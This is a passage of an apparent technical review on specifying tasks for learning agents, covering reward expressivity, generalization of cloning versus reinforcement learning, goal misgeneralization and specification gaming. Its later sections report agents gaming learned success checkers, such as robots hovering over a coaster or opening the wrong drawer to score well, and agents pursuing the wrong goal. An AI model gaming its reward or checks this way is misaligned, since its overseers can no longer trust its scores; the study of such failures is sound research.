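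Outside influences create more ambiguity. On a slippery vase grid, a robot that stays on the starting square may have tried to go up or left. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) describes the general problem, in which different actions combine with different uncontrolled causes to produce the same change. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that observations of one demonstrator, however many, cannot in general separate what each action does from how often the demonstrator chooses it. Under further conditions, several demonstrators who choose differently in the same environment, together with a few examples in which the actions are known, can provide the missing information.

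### What a reward can express

A person may also want something that neither a target state nor a reward for single actions can convey. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks, of three kinds, can be captured by a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state.

| Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | The guard always goes clockwise or always goes counterclockwise |
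| A partial ordering of policies | Clockwise is better than counterclockwise, and both are better than turning back |
| A partial ordering of trajectories | Reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or at least a subgoal in under 20 |

A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if each of them has a higher expected total reward, from the starting state, than every policy outside the set. It captures an ordering if the totals follow that order. Abel and colleagues proved that each kind of task includes cases that no such reward can capture.

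Their proof uses two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Suppose a guard alternates between a front room and a back room, and can check either the door or the window in each. The person wants the guard to check the door in one room and the window in the other, but doesn't care which room is which. Let $d_F$ and $w_F$ be the total rewards over the shift for always checking the door and always checking the window in the front room, and let $d_B$ and $w_B$ be the same totals for the back room.

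| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Front door, back window | $d_F + w_B$ | Yes |
| Front window, back door | $w_F + d_B$ | Yes |
| Both doors | $d_F + d_B$ | No |
| Both windows | $w_F + w_B$ | No |

The two acceptable policies' totals add up to $d_F + w_F + d_B + w_B$, and so do the two unacceptable policies' totals. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are.

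Abel and colleagues also give the example of always moving in the same direction, which fails on the ring too. Suppose the guard must move at every step. If one steady patrol earns less than the other, it is not the best policy, so changing its direction in just one room can give an unacceptable patrol that earns at least as much. If both steady patrols are the best possible, either direction is a best choice in every room, so an unacceptable patrol that mixes them earns just as much.

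Demonstrations do not avoid this problem if the learner has no memory. If the person demonstrates both steady patrols, the training data will contain both directions for every room, and a cloned policy will choose between them at random. Demonstrating only the clockwise patrol works, but it also requires the guard to go in a particular direction, which the person did not mean to ask for.

Sets of acceptable policies that no reward can express are not rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible sets in nearly all settings. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. For any finite environment and task, their algorithm can efficiently find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

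*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues that a reward of this kind can represent preferences over policies exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and the fifth concerns how delay changes the weight of an outcome.

### Results and manner

Some tasks are easy to define by their result. A pipe is repaired if it doesn't leak when someone turns on the water, and the customer seldom cares in what order the plumber used the tools. But a dance may end in the pose it began with, so its final state matters little compared with how the dancer moves.

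However, states alone can sometimes specify the manner of a behavior. *AMP* (2021) trains simulated characters to move in a given style by comparing their transitions from one state to the next with those in motion clips, which don't record the forces behind the movement. If the clip comes from a human actor, the character may be physically unable to match some transitions exactly, but the comparison still works well as a training objective for a wide range of behavior. A sequence of states can therefore specify a dance, though a single target state can't.

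A fair hearing is harder to specify. Suppose a judge must hear both sides before ruling. A final record that both sides spoke and the judge ruled would be the same even if the ruling came first. Recording the order of events would reveal an early ruling, but not a judge who decided beforehand and then sat through both speeches. That judge might also visibly act the same as a fair one, in which case a demonstration wouldn't show the difference either.

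### Recording the history in the state

Formally, any rule about how something is done, such as hearing both sides before ruling, becomes a rule about the current state if the state includes a record of what has happened so far. The new state is the full history, $h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, s_t)$. The next history is the current one plus the latest action and state, so its probability still depends only on the current history and action.

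Recording the history in the state also removes the inverse dynamics disagreement. Each new history contains the action that led to it, so only one action could have caused each transition. Pushing the box and carrying it now lead to different states. But a success example must then record a whole acceptable run, including its actions. The two forms become equivalent because the target now contains a demonstration.

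It also makes the state much larger. Abel and colleagues leave rewards based on history out of their analysis partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length. On the ring, that number doubles with every move.

| What the guard's state records | Number of states | Can a reward express "either direction, but steadily"? |
|---|---|---|
| Current room | 4 | No |
| Current room and last direction, if any | 12 | Yes |
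| Everything since the start | About 4.2 million after 20 moves | Yes |

Keeping only recent states can still leave a very large state space. By the bound in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026), one agent that remembers its last $m$ states as well as the current one can have up to $|S|^{m+1}$ states, where $|S|$ is the original number. For the vase grid's 17 states and a memory of five, the bound is about 24 million sequences, though most would be impossible.

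A larger state also requires more examples, because a full history never repeats within a run and seldom repeats between long runs. Unless the learner can tell which histories are alike, it can't apply what it learns after one history to another. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, show this with a combination lock that has ten positions, where a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. An agent that saw its current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while one that saw only its past actions had not reached the end after 800,000.

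They found a similar effect when they trained a language model with four billion parameters on logic puzzles. The model solved 76.1% of Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, when it was given the current state of the puzzle, but 2.5% when it was given its past actions instead. On Sudoku the difference was smaller, 97.1% compared with 92.3%. None of these tasks depends on how the agent reached its current position, so the experiments measure how much unnecessary history hurts performance. A task that depends on how something is done would need at least some of that history.

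The 12-state version of the ring suggests a compromise of recording only what the task needs. A *reward machine* does this with a small set of memory states that change when relevant events occur. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a robot that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. Its position in the office isn't enough to tell whether it has earned the reward, so a yes-or-no record of whether it has visited the coffee machine is also needed. As *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains, the added memory makes the reward depend on the current state again, so standard learning methods work. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can also express a preference for using each of two actions once, the same pattern as the door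 and the window.

Someone still has to decide what to record. For the steady guard, that is one direction, but few people could list everything that makes a hearing fair, and a target that omits something can have side effects. The learner can try to infer the memory from behavior, but the number of histories again makes this difficult. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that starts with short histories and then queries how the demonstrator would act after selected longer ones. The method picks pairs of histories on which the remaining candidate machines are evenly split, so a useful answer can rule out half of them.

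## Which form generalizes better?

A learner generalizes when it does well in situations its training did not cover. Robots and language models that practice toward a result usually generalize better than those that only copy demonstrations. But the two groups differ both in what the person specified and in whether the learner practiced. Treating these differences separately gives four kinds of learner.

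| What the person specifies | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| How to do the task | Behavioral cloning | DAgger, GAIL |
| The result | Cloning recorded runs after relabeling them with goals they reached | Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, or any training on a reward for success |

To isolate the effect of the specification, a study has to compare two learners that are trained the same way. Most studies compare behavioral cloning with practice on a reward for success, which differ in both the specification and the training method.

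Some results from earlier sections suggest that each difference matters. DAgger kept the racing kart on its track where cloning had failed. The expert still specified actions, so the improvement came from training on the states the learner reached. GAIL and AIRL both let the learner practice, but only AIRL's inferred reward was useful for the robot with disabled front legs.

Many older results are little help in deciding which form generalizes better, because they tested agents only in the conditions they were trained in. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, point out that the usual tests for imitation, such as Atari games and simulated walking robots, have this problem. They propose a set of mazes in which no test maze appears in the training data. Even new mazes can be too easy. If the start is always at the lower left and the goal at the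 upper right, an agent can get a long way by mostly going up and right, regardless of the walls.

### Robots with unfamiliar objects and positions

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison for robots. The study used a *vision-language-action model*, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot's next movement. The model's task was to pick up an object in simulation and put it on a plate or other receptacle. Training included 16 objects, 16 tables and varied starting positions.

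One version of the model cloned demonstrations from a motion-planning program. Its performance improved with up to about 16,000 demonstrations, then leveled off through the largest set of 64,000. The other version practiced with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and received a reward of 1 for placing the object correctly and 0.1 for grasping and holding it. After about 400,000 steps of practice, it overtook the best cloned policy on unseen objects and tables, and by the end of training it did 42.6% better on them.

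The table shows some of their further tests. The last two columns give each policy's success rate as a share of its own rate under training conditions.

| Test | Cloning | Practice | Share kept by cloning | Share kept by practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| New table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong visual noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
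| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New positions of object and plate | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that practice helps greatly with movement, somewhat with objects and instructions, and not at all with visual changes. This is true of the shares, but the practiced policy has a higher success rate in every row. They also call the two policies comparable under training conditions, though the practiced policy leads there by almost 16 percentage points. Practice made the robot better at the task in general, and much of that lead carried over to new tables.

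The pattern makes sense if practice helps most with things a robot's own actions can change. An arm that misses a grasp during practice ends up in an odd position and can learn to recover. It can't change how the table looks, so it practiced on the same 16 tables used in the demonstrations. The cloned policy's training data contained no failed grasps. When the policy missed a grasp, it continued to the next part of the motion anyway, and with an unfamiliar object it sometimes kept trying to grasp what it was already holding.

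So most of the gap may be due to practice rather than to specifying a result. DAgger would have been a good test of this, because the motion planner could have supplied the right action in every state the learner reached, but the study did not include it. The winning policy also learned from more than the result. It started from a model that had cloned 140 demonstrations, which roughly halved the practice it needed without changing its eventual performance. The small reward for grasping also gave it some information about how to do the task.

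Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one kind of task, worked only in simulation, and used a planner's demonstrations, which may vary less than a person's. The demonstrations also needed cleaning, because about a third of the recorded actions barely moved the arm and a policy that cloned them often got stuck.

### A stronger clone

How well a clone generalizes also depends on how it was trained. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with 2,000 demonstrations and stopped the cloning early. Their clone's success rate in unseen conditions averaged 62%, compared with about 55% for the original, which had used 16,000 demonstrations and eight times as many training steps.

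They also tried three ways of combining cloning with practice: starting PPO from the cloned policy, penalizing the policy for departing from the clone's actions, and cloning the demonstrations during practice. The penalty and the extra cloning both faded to zero partway through training.

| Policy | Training conditions | New visuals | New objects and instructions | New positions and movements | Average of unseen conditions |
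|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 82% | 74% | 60% | 46% | 62% |
| Practice, 2 million steps | 92% | 76% | 75% | 82% | 77% |
| Practice from the clone, 1 million steps | 87% | 78% | 69% | 51% | 69% |
| Practice with a fading penalty, 1 million steps | 93% | 76% | 76% | 79% | 77% |
| Practice with fading cloning, 1 million steps | 91% | 74% | 73% | 74% | 74% |

Better cloning therefore closed about a quarter of the original gap in unseen conditions, and almost all of the gap for new visuals. The gap for movement remained large, and starting from the clone did little to close it, which suggests that the clone's way of moving is hard to unlearn. With the fading penalty, demonstrations halved the practice needed without hurting generalization. Poyarkov and colleagues trained each policy only once or twice, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

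### Whole tasks left out of training

A harder test is to leave a whole task out of training. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) did this with another version of the same kind of model. The reward depended only on the result, with 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one.

One experiment used three sets of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, and held out one task from a set at a time. One copy of the model cloned 450 demonstrations of the other nine tasks, and another copy practiced those nine. Both passed 90% success on the tasks they trained on. Practice improved the success rate on all nine held-out tasks tested. Cloning improved it on one, from 57.8% to 74.6%, and lowered it on most of the others, often to 0%.

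Both copies started from a model that had cloned one demonstration of each task, apparently including the held-out ones, so the cloned copy's collapse is partly due to forgetting what it had already learned. The gains from practice are better evidence of generalization, because the agent improved on a task it never practiced. Its success rate on one held-out task, picking up a bowl from between a plate and a small dish, rose from 43.3% to 71.8%.

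Practice also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Averaged over four sets of tasks, a model that cloned one demonstration per task succeeded 48.9% of the time, and practice raised this to 96.9%. Cloning alone with 50 demonstrations per task gave 91.0%. In a further test, policies trained only in simulation controlled a physical two-armed robot in front of backgrounds they had not seen. Over four tasks, they succeeded on average 17.5% of the time with cloning alone and 38.5% with practice added.

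A reward for the result also lets an agent find methods that no demonstration contains. In one of the *SimpleVLA-RL* tasks, the demonstrations showed the robot picking up a can and setting it down beside a pot. After practice, the policy sometimes pushed the can across the table instead. This shortcut is sensible if only the can's position matters, but not if pushing it could easily scratch the table.

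But practice is useful only if the agent sometimes succeeds. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, trained a smaller model on ten simulated tasks. With practice but no demonstrations of these tasks, the model averaged a 24% success rate and never succeeded on five of them. Cloning ten demonstrations per task gave 70%, and cloning 100 gave 89%. The best method reached 93% by starting with ten demonstrations, then practicing while cloning its own fastest successes. It learned more direct movements than the demonstrator's. To open a window, for example, the arm went straight to the handle instead of moving up and then down. These tests all used the training tasks, so they show how demonstrations can get practice started but don't measure how well the result generalizes.

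### Joining parts of known routes

Specifying a result without practice is the least familiar of the four combinations. The learner applies hindsight relabeling to a fixed set of recordings, then clones the actions instead of using reinforcement learning. This simple method gives a policy that accepts any target state. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) showed in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that such a policy is not guaranteed to reach a goal from a starting point that never appeared in the same run as that goal, even if other runs together cover the whole route.

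Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot has three kinds of recorded run, all equally common:

- from the mailroom through the lobby to the office
- from the mailroom to the loading dock
- from the kitchen through the lobby to the workshop

Someone now asks the robot to go from the mailroom to the workshop. The recordings cover the whole route, since the first kind of run leads from the mailroom to the lobby and the third leads from there to the workshop. But no run that began in the mailroom reached the workshop, so the policy has no example of what to do in the mailroom when the workshop is the goal, and it may well go to the loading dock instead.

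More recordings of the same three kinds would not help. Ghugare and colleagues make this precise by comparing the recorded runs with the policy that results from cloning them all together without goals:

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_h \beta_h(a \mid s)\,p(h \mid s)$$

Here $h$ is the kind of run, $\beta_h$ is the policy behind it, and $p(h \mid s)$ is the chance that a run passing through state $s$ is of that kind. From the mailroom, this combined policy goes to the lobby half the time, and from the lobby it goes to the workshop half the time. It therefore gets from the mailroom to the workshop in 25% of attempts, but none of the recordings do, however many there are. The guard who tossed a coin once per shift and the guard who tossed one in every room differ in the same way.

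Reinforcement learning can solve this problem from the same recordings, without any practice, if it uses *temporal-difference learning*. This method estimates the value of an action partly from its estimate for the next state. If arriving at the workshop is worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the third kind of run gives the lobby a value of 0.9 for that goal. Going from the mailroom to the lobby is then worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, even though the two values come from different runs. Researchers call this way of combining runs *stitching*.

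Ghugare and colleagues built new maze recordings to test for stitching, because most of the supposedly unseen pairs of start and goal in a standard benchmark did occur together in its data. Two well-known methods based on relabeling and cloning performed poorly on the new recordings. For one of them, neither ten times more data nor a deeper network helped much.

Adding the missing pairs to the training data did help. To create them, the researchers take a recorded step and its goal, find a state similar to that goal in another run, and replace the goal with a later state from that run. For example, a step from the mailroom with the lobby as its goal gets the workshop as its new goal. This improved both methods on five of six maze tasks, and across all the experiments it raised success by a factor of up to 2.5.

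Deciding which states are similar is the weak point. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) notes that the new goals may be unreachable. This would happen on the vase grid if the learner compared only the robot's position. A run that broke the vase and a run that left it whole can both pass through the top right square. If the learner joined them, the robot would wrongly learn that it can break the vase and still end with the vase whole. The 2025 method instead estimates the probability of reaching a goal and favors actions that raise it.

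### More boxes and longer routes

Methods other than temporal-difference learning can also stitch. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) compared temporal-difference learning with methods that learn only from what happened later in the same run, such as contrastive learning. All the agents practiced carrying boxes to target squares on a small grid.

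In one test, the agents learned to move boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighboring quarter, then had to move them to the opposite quarter, which takes two familiar moves in a row. With one box, temporal-difference learning did this almost perfectly, while the other methods did much worse than in training. But its success rate fell with more boxes and was zero with four. The agent often took one box toward the final quarter too early, which left the boxes in an arrangement it had never seen during training.

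In the other test, some boxes were already on their targets during training, and the agents later had to move all of them. The agents had seen every arrangement of boxes before, but not in combination with that goal. Most methods of both types did nearly as well as in training. Larger networks narrowed the remaining gap more than the choice of method did.

This last result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a deeper network did not help. The agents that benefited from larger networks estimated which actions lead to a goal and collected new data as they practiced, while those in the earlier study copied actions from a fixed set of recordings. Either difference could explain why size helped in only one study, and the two studies do not show which.

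Similar questions arise about distance. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an agent that has learned to reach nearby goals will also reach distant ones. Their answer uses a learned distance $d$ that satisfies the triangle inequality:

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

A route from state $s$ to goal $g$ through a third state $w$ can never be shorter than the shortest route from $s$ to $g$. When $w$ lies on a shortest route, the two lengths are equal, so the action that brings the agent closer to $w$ also brings it closer to $g$. An agent that always reduces its distance to the target therefore acts the same whether the target is the final goal or a stop along the way. The two intermediate images that V-JEPA 2 needed to pick up and place a cup would give such an agent no advantage.

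Myers and colleagues proved that if this agent acts optimally from every state for every goal within some distance, it acts optimally for all goals. The proof repeatedly doubles that distance. An agent that can cover any two-step route can cover a four-step route by treating it as two shorter ones, and the same argument extends to eight steps, 16, and so on.

The proof assumes that the agent's distances are right and that the agent has mastered short routes everywhere, so it does not apply to regions the agent has never visited. In practice, networks built to satisfy the inequality have not always helped. On the box grid, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that such a network learned more slowly and generalized worse than ordinary contrastive learning. They suspect that a network designed to represent one-way differences was needlessly complicated there, because every route is as long as its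 reverse. The vase grid does have a one-way difference, since the robot can break the vase but not mend it.

### Language models and new rules

The slogan for this debate comes from a study of language models by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the usual name for cloning when the learner is a language model. The researchers trained a model with 11 billion parameters to combine four card values to make 24 in a card game, and to follow directions through city streets. They then changed the rules of both tasks. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings had all counted as 10, and now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model had learned to give compass directions and now had to use left and right.

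| Accuracy under the new rules, text version | Starting model | After more cloning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

More cloning made the model worse at following the new rules, and reinforcement learning made it somewhat better. As in the robot studies, the starting model had already been trained with some cloning, which it needed to give answers in the right format. In the navigation task, the model was also rewarded for each correct action, not just for arriving. That makes the navigation half of the study closer to DAgger than to learning from a target state, and it supports the value of practice more than the value of specifying results.

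*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the failure to the training data. If a king counts as 10 in every example of the card game, a model can get them all right without reading the rule, the same kind of shortcut as braking when the dashboard light is on. The researchers varied the instructions during training and included worked reasoning in the demonstrations. Cloning then matched or beat reinforcement learning on the card game and on Sokoban puzzles, both with new instructions and on harder problems.

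How much the demonstrator knows also affects generalization. Zisselman and colleagues hid some information about the task from the people giving demonstrations, who then had to search for the solution, so the recordings showed how to search. Policies cloned from these recordings did better on new tasks than policies cloned from fully informed experts, both in video games and on a physical robot inserting pegs into holes. An expert who knows where the hole is goes straight to it, so the recording doesn't show how to find the hole when it has moved.

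### Good skills and the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. The standard example, from Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, often going straight past the coin.

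The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, so the reward was not at fault. But in every training level, running to the end earned the same reward as looking for the coin, so training favored neither. In another of their experiments, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going there after the cheese had moved. Similarly, a single detour on the vase grid fits both a concern for the vase and a preference for the left side of the room.

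Demonstrations in the same levels would not have shown whether the goal was to collect the coin or to run right, since a person collecting the coin would also run right every time. So this problem affects both forms of specification, but practice can make it harder to notice, because a well-practiced agent carries out the wrong task competently, whereas a cloned policy in an unfamiliar level may just get stuck. By that reasoning, the recovery skills that Liu and colleagues observed would also help a robot successfully deliver the wrong object.

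The remedy is to vary whatever the agent might mistake for the goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. Goal-conditioned learning provides some of this variety by itself, because an agent that always runs to the right will miss most of its targets. But it helps only with features that differ between targets, so it doesn't help with the condition of a vase that is whole in every target picture.

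### Different bodies and abilities

Target states have a clearer advantage when the learner has a different body from the demonstrator. Joint movements recorded on an arm with seven joints cannot be replayed directly on an arm with five, but both arms can put a cup on a shelf. The second arm can therefore use the same target, but it needs its own policy, so it still has to learn what its movements do.

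This works only if the target leaves out the demonstrator's body. A photograph of a finished job may include the demonstrator's hand, and a robot that tries to match the whole image will treat the hand as part of the goal. Someone has to crop the hand out or choose an encoding that gives it little weight.

Differences in ability cause a similar problem even when the bodies are alike. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in the essay *Against Mimicry* that an agent less capable than its demonstrator may do badly by copying as closely as it can. Suppose a waiter carries a full tray on one hand and spills it once in 100 trips. A robot might spill it 40 times in 100 if it copied the waiter, but only twice if it used both hands. The customer would prefer the two-handed method, even though it looks less like the demonstration. A robot whose target is a full tray on the table can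 choose the method that suits its abilities.

A target gives less guidance when the manner of moving matters or the skill is hard to discover. Wang, Mungai and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, therefore used both forms to teach a humanoid robot to walk, jump and climb over boxes. The robot practiced two tasks with one policy. In the first, its reward depended on how closely its pose and speed matched a recorded human motion, with terms of the form

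$$c\,\exp\left(-\kappa\,\frac{\lVert e \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $e$ is the difference from the recording, $\sigma$ sets the scale for that kind of error, and $c$ and $\kappa$ set the size of the reward and how fast it falls. In the second task, the robot had to reach a randomly chosen place, and the recordings played no part in the reward.

In both tasks, the policy's inputs were the robot's own state and the place it should reach. It never received the recording, so it could not learn to depend on having a motion to follow. Training began mostly with imitation, and simulated forces helped hold the robot up. As the robot improved, these forces faded and the random goals became more common.

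Both tasks involve practice, so this design compares the two forms without the difference in practice that confounds most of the other studies. The researchers describe policies that only track recordings as brittle outside the recorded motions, and policies that only pursue a goal as adaptable but poor in movement quality. They report that their combined policy reached new goals while still moving naturally, and that on a physical robot it could chain its skills into long runs over boxes. They expect this to work mainly when a new task can reuse or rearrange the recorded skills, while a fundamentally new movement would need something more.

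## Which form is easier to game?

An agent games a specification when it scores well without doing what the author wanted. Target states are easier to game than demonstrations. A *success checker*, such as a program, a trained classifier or a reward model, decides whether a state meets the target. An agent that practices toward the target searches for any state the checker accepts, including states nobody thought of when choosing the examples. Training a cloned policy only compares its actions with recorded ones, so the policy doesn't search for states that score well.

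As with generalization, much of the difference comes from whether the policy learns through practice. A policy cloned from relabeled recordings pursues target states without searching for loopholes, while an imitator that practices against a discriminator can game the discriminator's score.

### States that fool a classifier

Suppose a user wants a robot to push a mug onto a coaster, and trains a classifier on photographs of successes and failures. The mug hides the coaster in every success but in none of the failures, so the classifier could label all the photographs correctly by checking only whether the coaster is visible. A robot that practices with this classifier as its reward may learn to hold its gripper over the coaster without moving the mug.

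A low error rate gives little protection against this. If the classifier wrongly accepts one failed state in 1,000, a robot that passes through 20,000 failed states will reach about 20 that the classifier accepts, and training will make the robot return to them. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, explain that the robot can reach states unlike any the classifier was trained on. Ruling this out in advance would take examples of failure from the entire state space, which few users could provide.

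In a test of a fixed classifier, a physical robot arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The user supplied 80 success examples for each task. The arm failed all ten trials of each task.

A hand-written target can go wrong in a similar way. For the cloth task, the researchers also tried rewarding the gripper for getting close to its final position. The gripper went straight there without draping the cloth.

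### Using the agent's own states as failures

One remedy is to keep updating the classifier with the states the agent finds. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, introduced a method of this kind called VICE, which adapts inverse reinforcement learning to work from success examples instead of full demonstrations. It repeats three steps:

1. Let the policy practice, and record the states it reaches.
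2. Train the classifier to output 1 on the user's success examples and 0 on the policy's states.
3. Train the policy on the updated classifier's reward, and go back to step 1.

If the robot starts covering the coaster with its gripper, those states enter the training data as failures and stop earning reward. The robot's real successes are also labeled as failures, but they look like the user's examples, so they keep a higher score. If half of the policy's states are real successes, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of examples and policy states would output $1/(1+0.5)$, or about 0.67, for a success and 0 for everything else.

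That output would fall toward 0.5 as the robot improved. VICE corrects for this by giving its classifier the same form as AIRL's discriminator, which accounts for how likely the policy was to choose each action. If training converges, the part used as the reward equals the logarithm of the probability of success.

Singh and colleagues report that VICE can need several thousand success examples, or around 50,000 when the examples are images, as well as millions of steps of practice. With too few examples, the classifier can memorize them and reject real successes that look slightly different. The original method also needs an action for each success example, which a photograph doesn't show. Singh and colleagues fill in the missing action with one from the current policy, and they reduce practice by reusing old attempts.

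Training can also be unstable. In *REBOOT*, Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023) used VICE to teach a four-fingered robot hand to turn objects, with 400 success images per task. They found that VICE worked only with strong regularization. One technique was to train the classifier on blends of two images and their labels, so that its output changed gradually.

### Asking a person

The other remedy is to have a person check some of the states that the classifier accepts. In Singh and colleagues' method, the robot stops at fixed intervals, shows the person an image of one state it has reached since its last question, and asks whether the task is done. It picks the state that the classifier rates most likely to be a success.

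A common alternative is to ask about the states where the classifier is least certain, but this worked less well. The questions are meant to find failures that the classifier accepts, and those are among the high-scoring states, which are also the ones the robot is learning to reach.

The person answered 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, or at most about one for every 250 states the robot visited. The table gives success rates over ten trials on the physical arm. Its "VICE" entries refer to the version that reuses old attempts.

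| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book on shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The combination works well because the person's positive answers give VICE more success examples, and VICE uses all the states the person never sees. Training took between 90 minutes and four hours per task. The person can still judge only what the image shows, so they may accept a failure that looks like success on camera.

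An exact checker would remove the problem, but it may be harder to learn from. In simulation, the researchers trained a robot to open a door using the true success signal. The robot failed in at least four of five training runs, while VICE with questions succeeded almost every time. The true signal was sparse, while the learned reward often rises gradually as the robot gets closer to success.

### When success and failure rise together

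Newer systems replace the classifier for each task with a general reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Developers usually check that the model separates successes from failures and that the robot's success rate rises during training. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model can pass both checks while the robot learns to act on the wrong object.

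In the main test, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimeters. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimeters further and didn't complete the task.

A reward model called Robometer received eight frames from each attempt, and its estimated probability of success at the last frame was the reward. The researchers used the simulator's records to determine the actual outcomes. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

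| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer opened | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point increase is within the margin of error of ±3.6 points. Every row used the same policy, task and training method, so the learned rewards caused the additional wrong-drawer failures. The result also held in a repeat comparison with three more training runs each for Robometer and the simulator's signal.

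Robometer passed the accuracy check because most failures were easy to recognize. For a randomly chosen success and failure from the initial policy, Robometer gave the success the higher score 85% of the time. But only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. Successes outscored those 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance, and outscored the other 352 failures 91.4% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

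$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Robometer's scores depended on whether the robot opened a drawer, but hardly on which one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher.

### Which failures grow

The success rate rose because training replaced low-scoring failures with anything that scored better, including both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that rewards a high score and penalizes moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy gives each attempt $\tau$ a probability of

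$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the attempt's score and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The table applies this to the drawer task with $\beta = 0.5$. For simplicity, it gives every attempt the average score for its outcome.

| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
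| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though they score slightly lower than successes. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. On the drawer task, an outcome can replace any other attempt, and the average score over all attempts was only 0.32.

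When the penalty is weak, the highest scores matter most. In another test on the drawer task, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise inputs to an unchanged network, and training settled on the inputs with the highest scores. In one training run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. The usual check on the success rate would have caught this drop.

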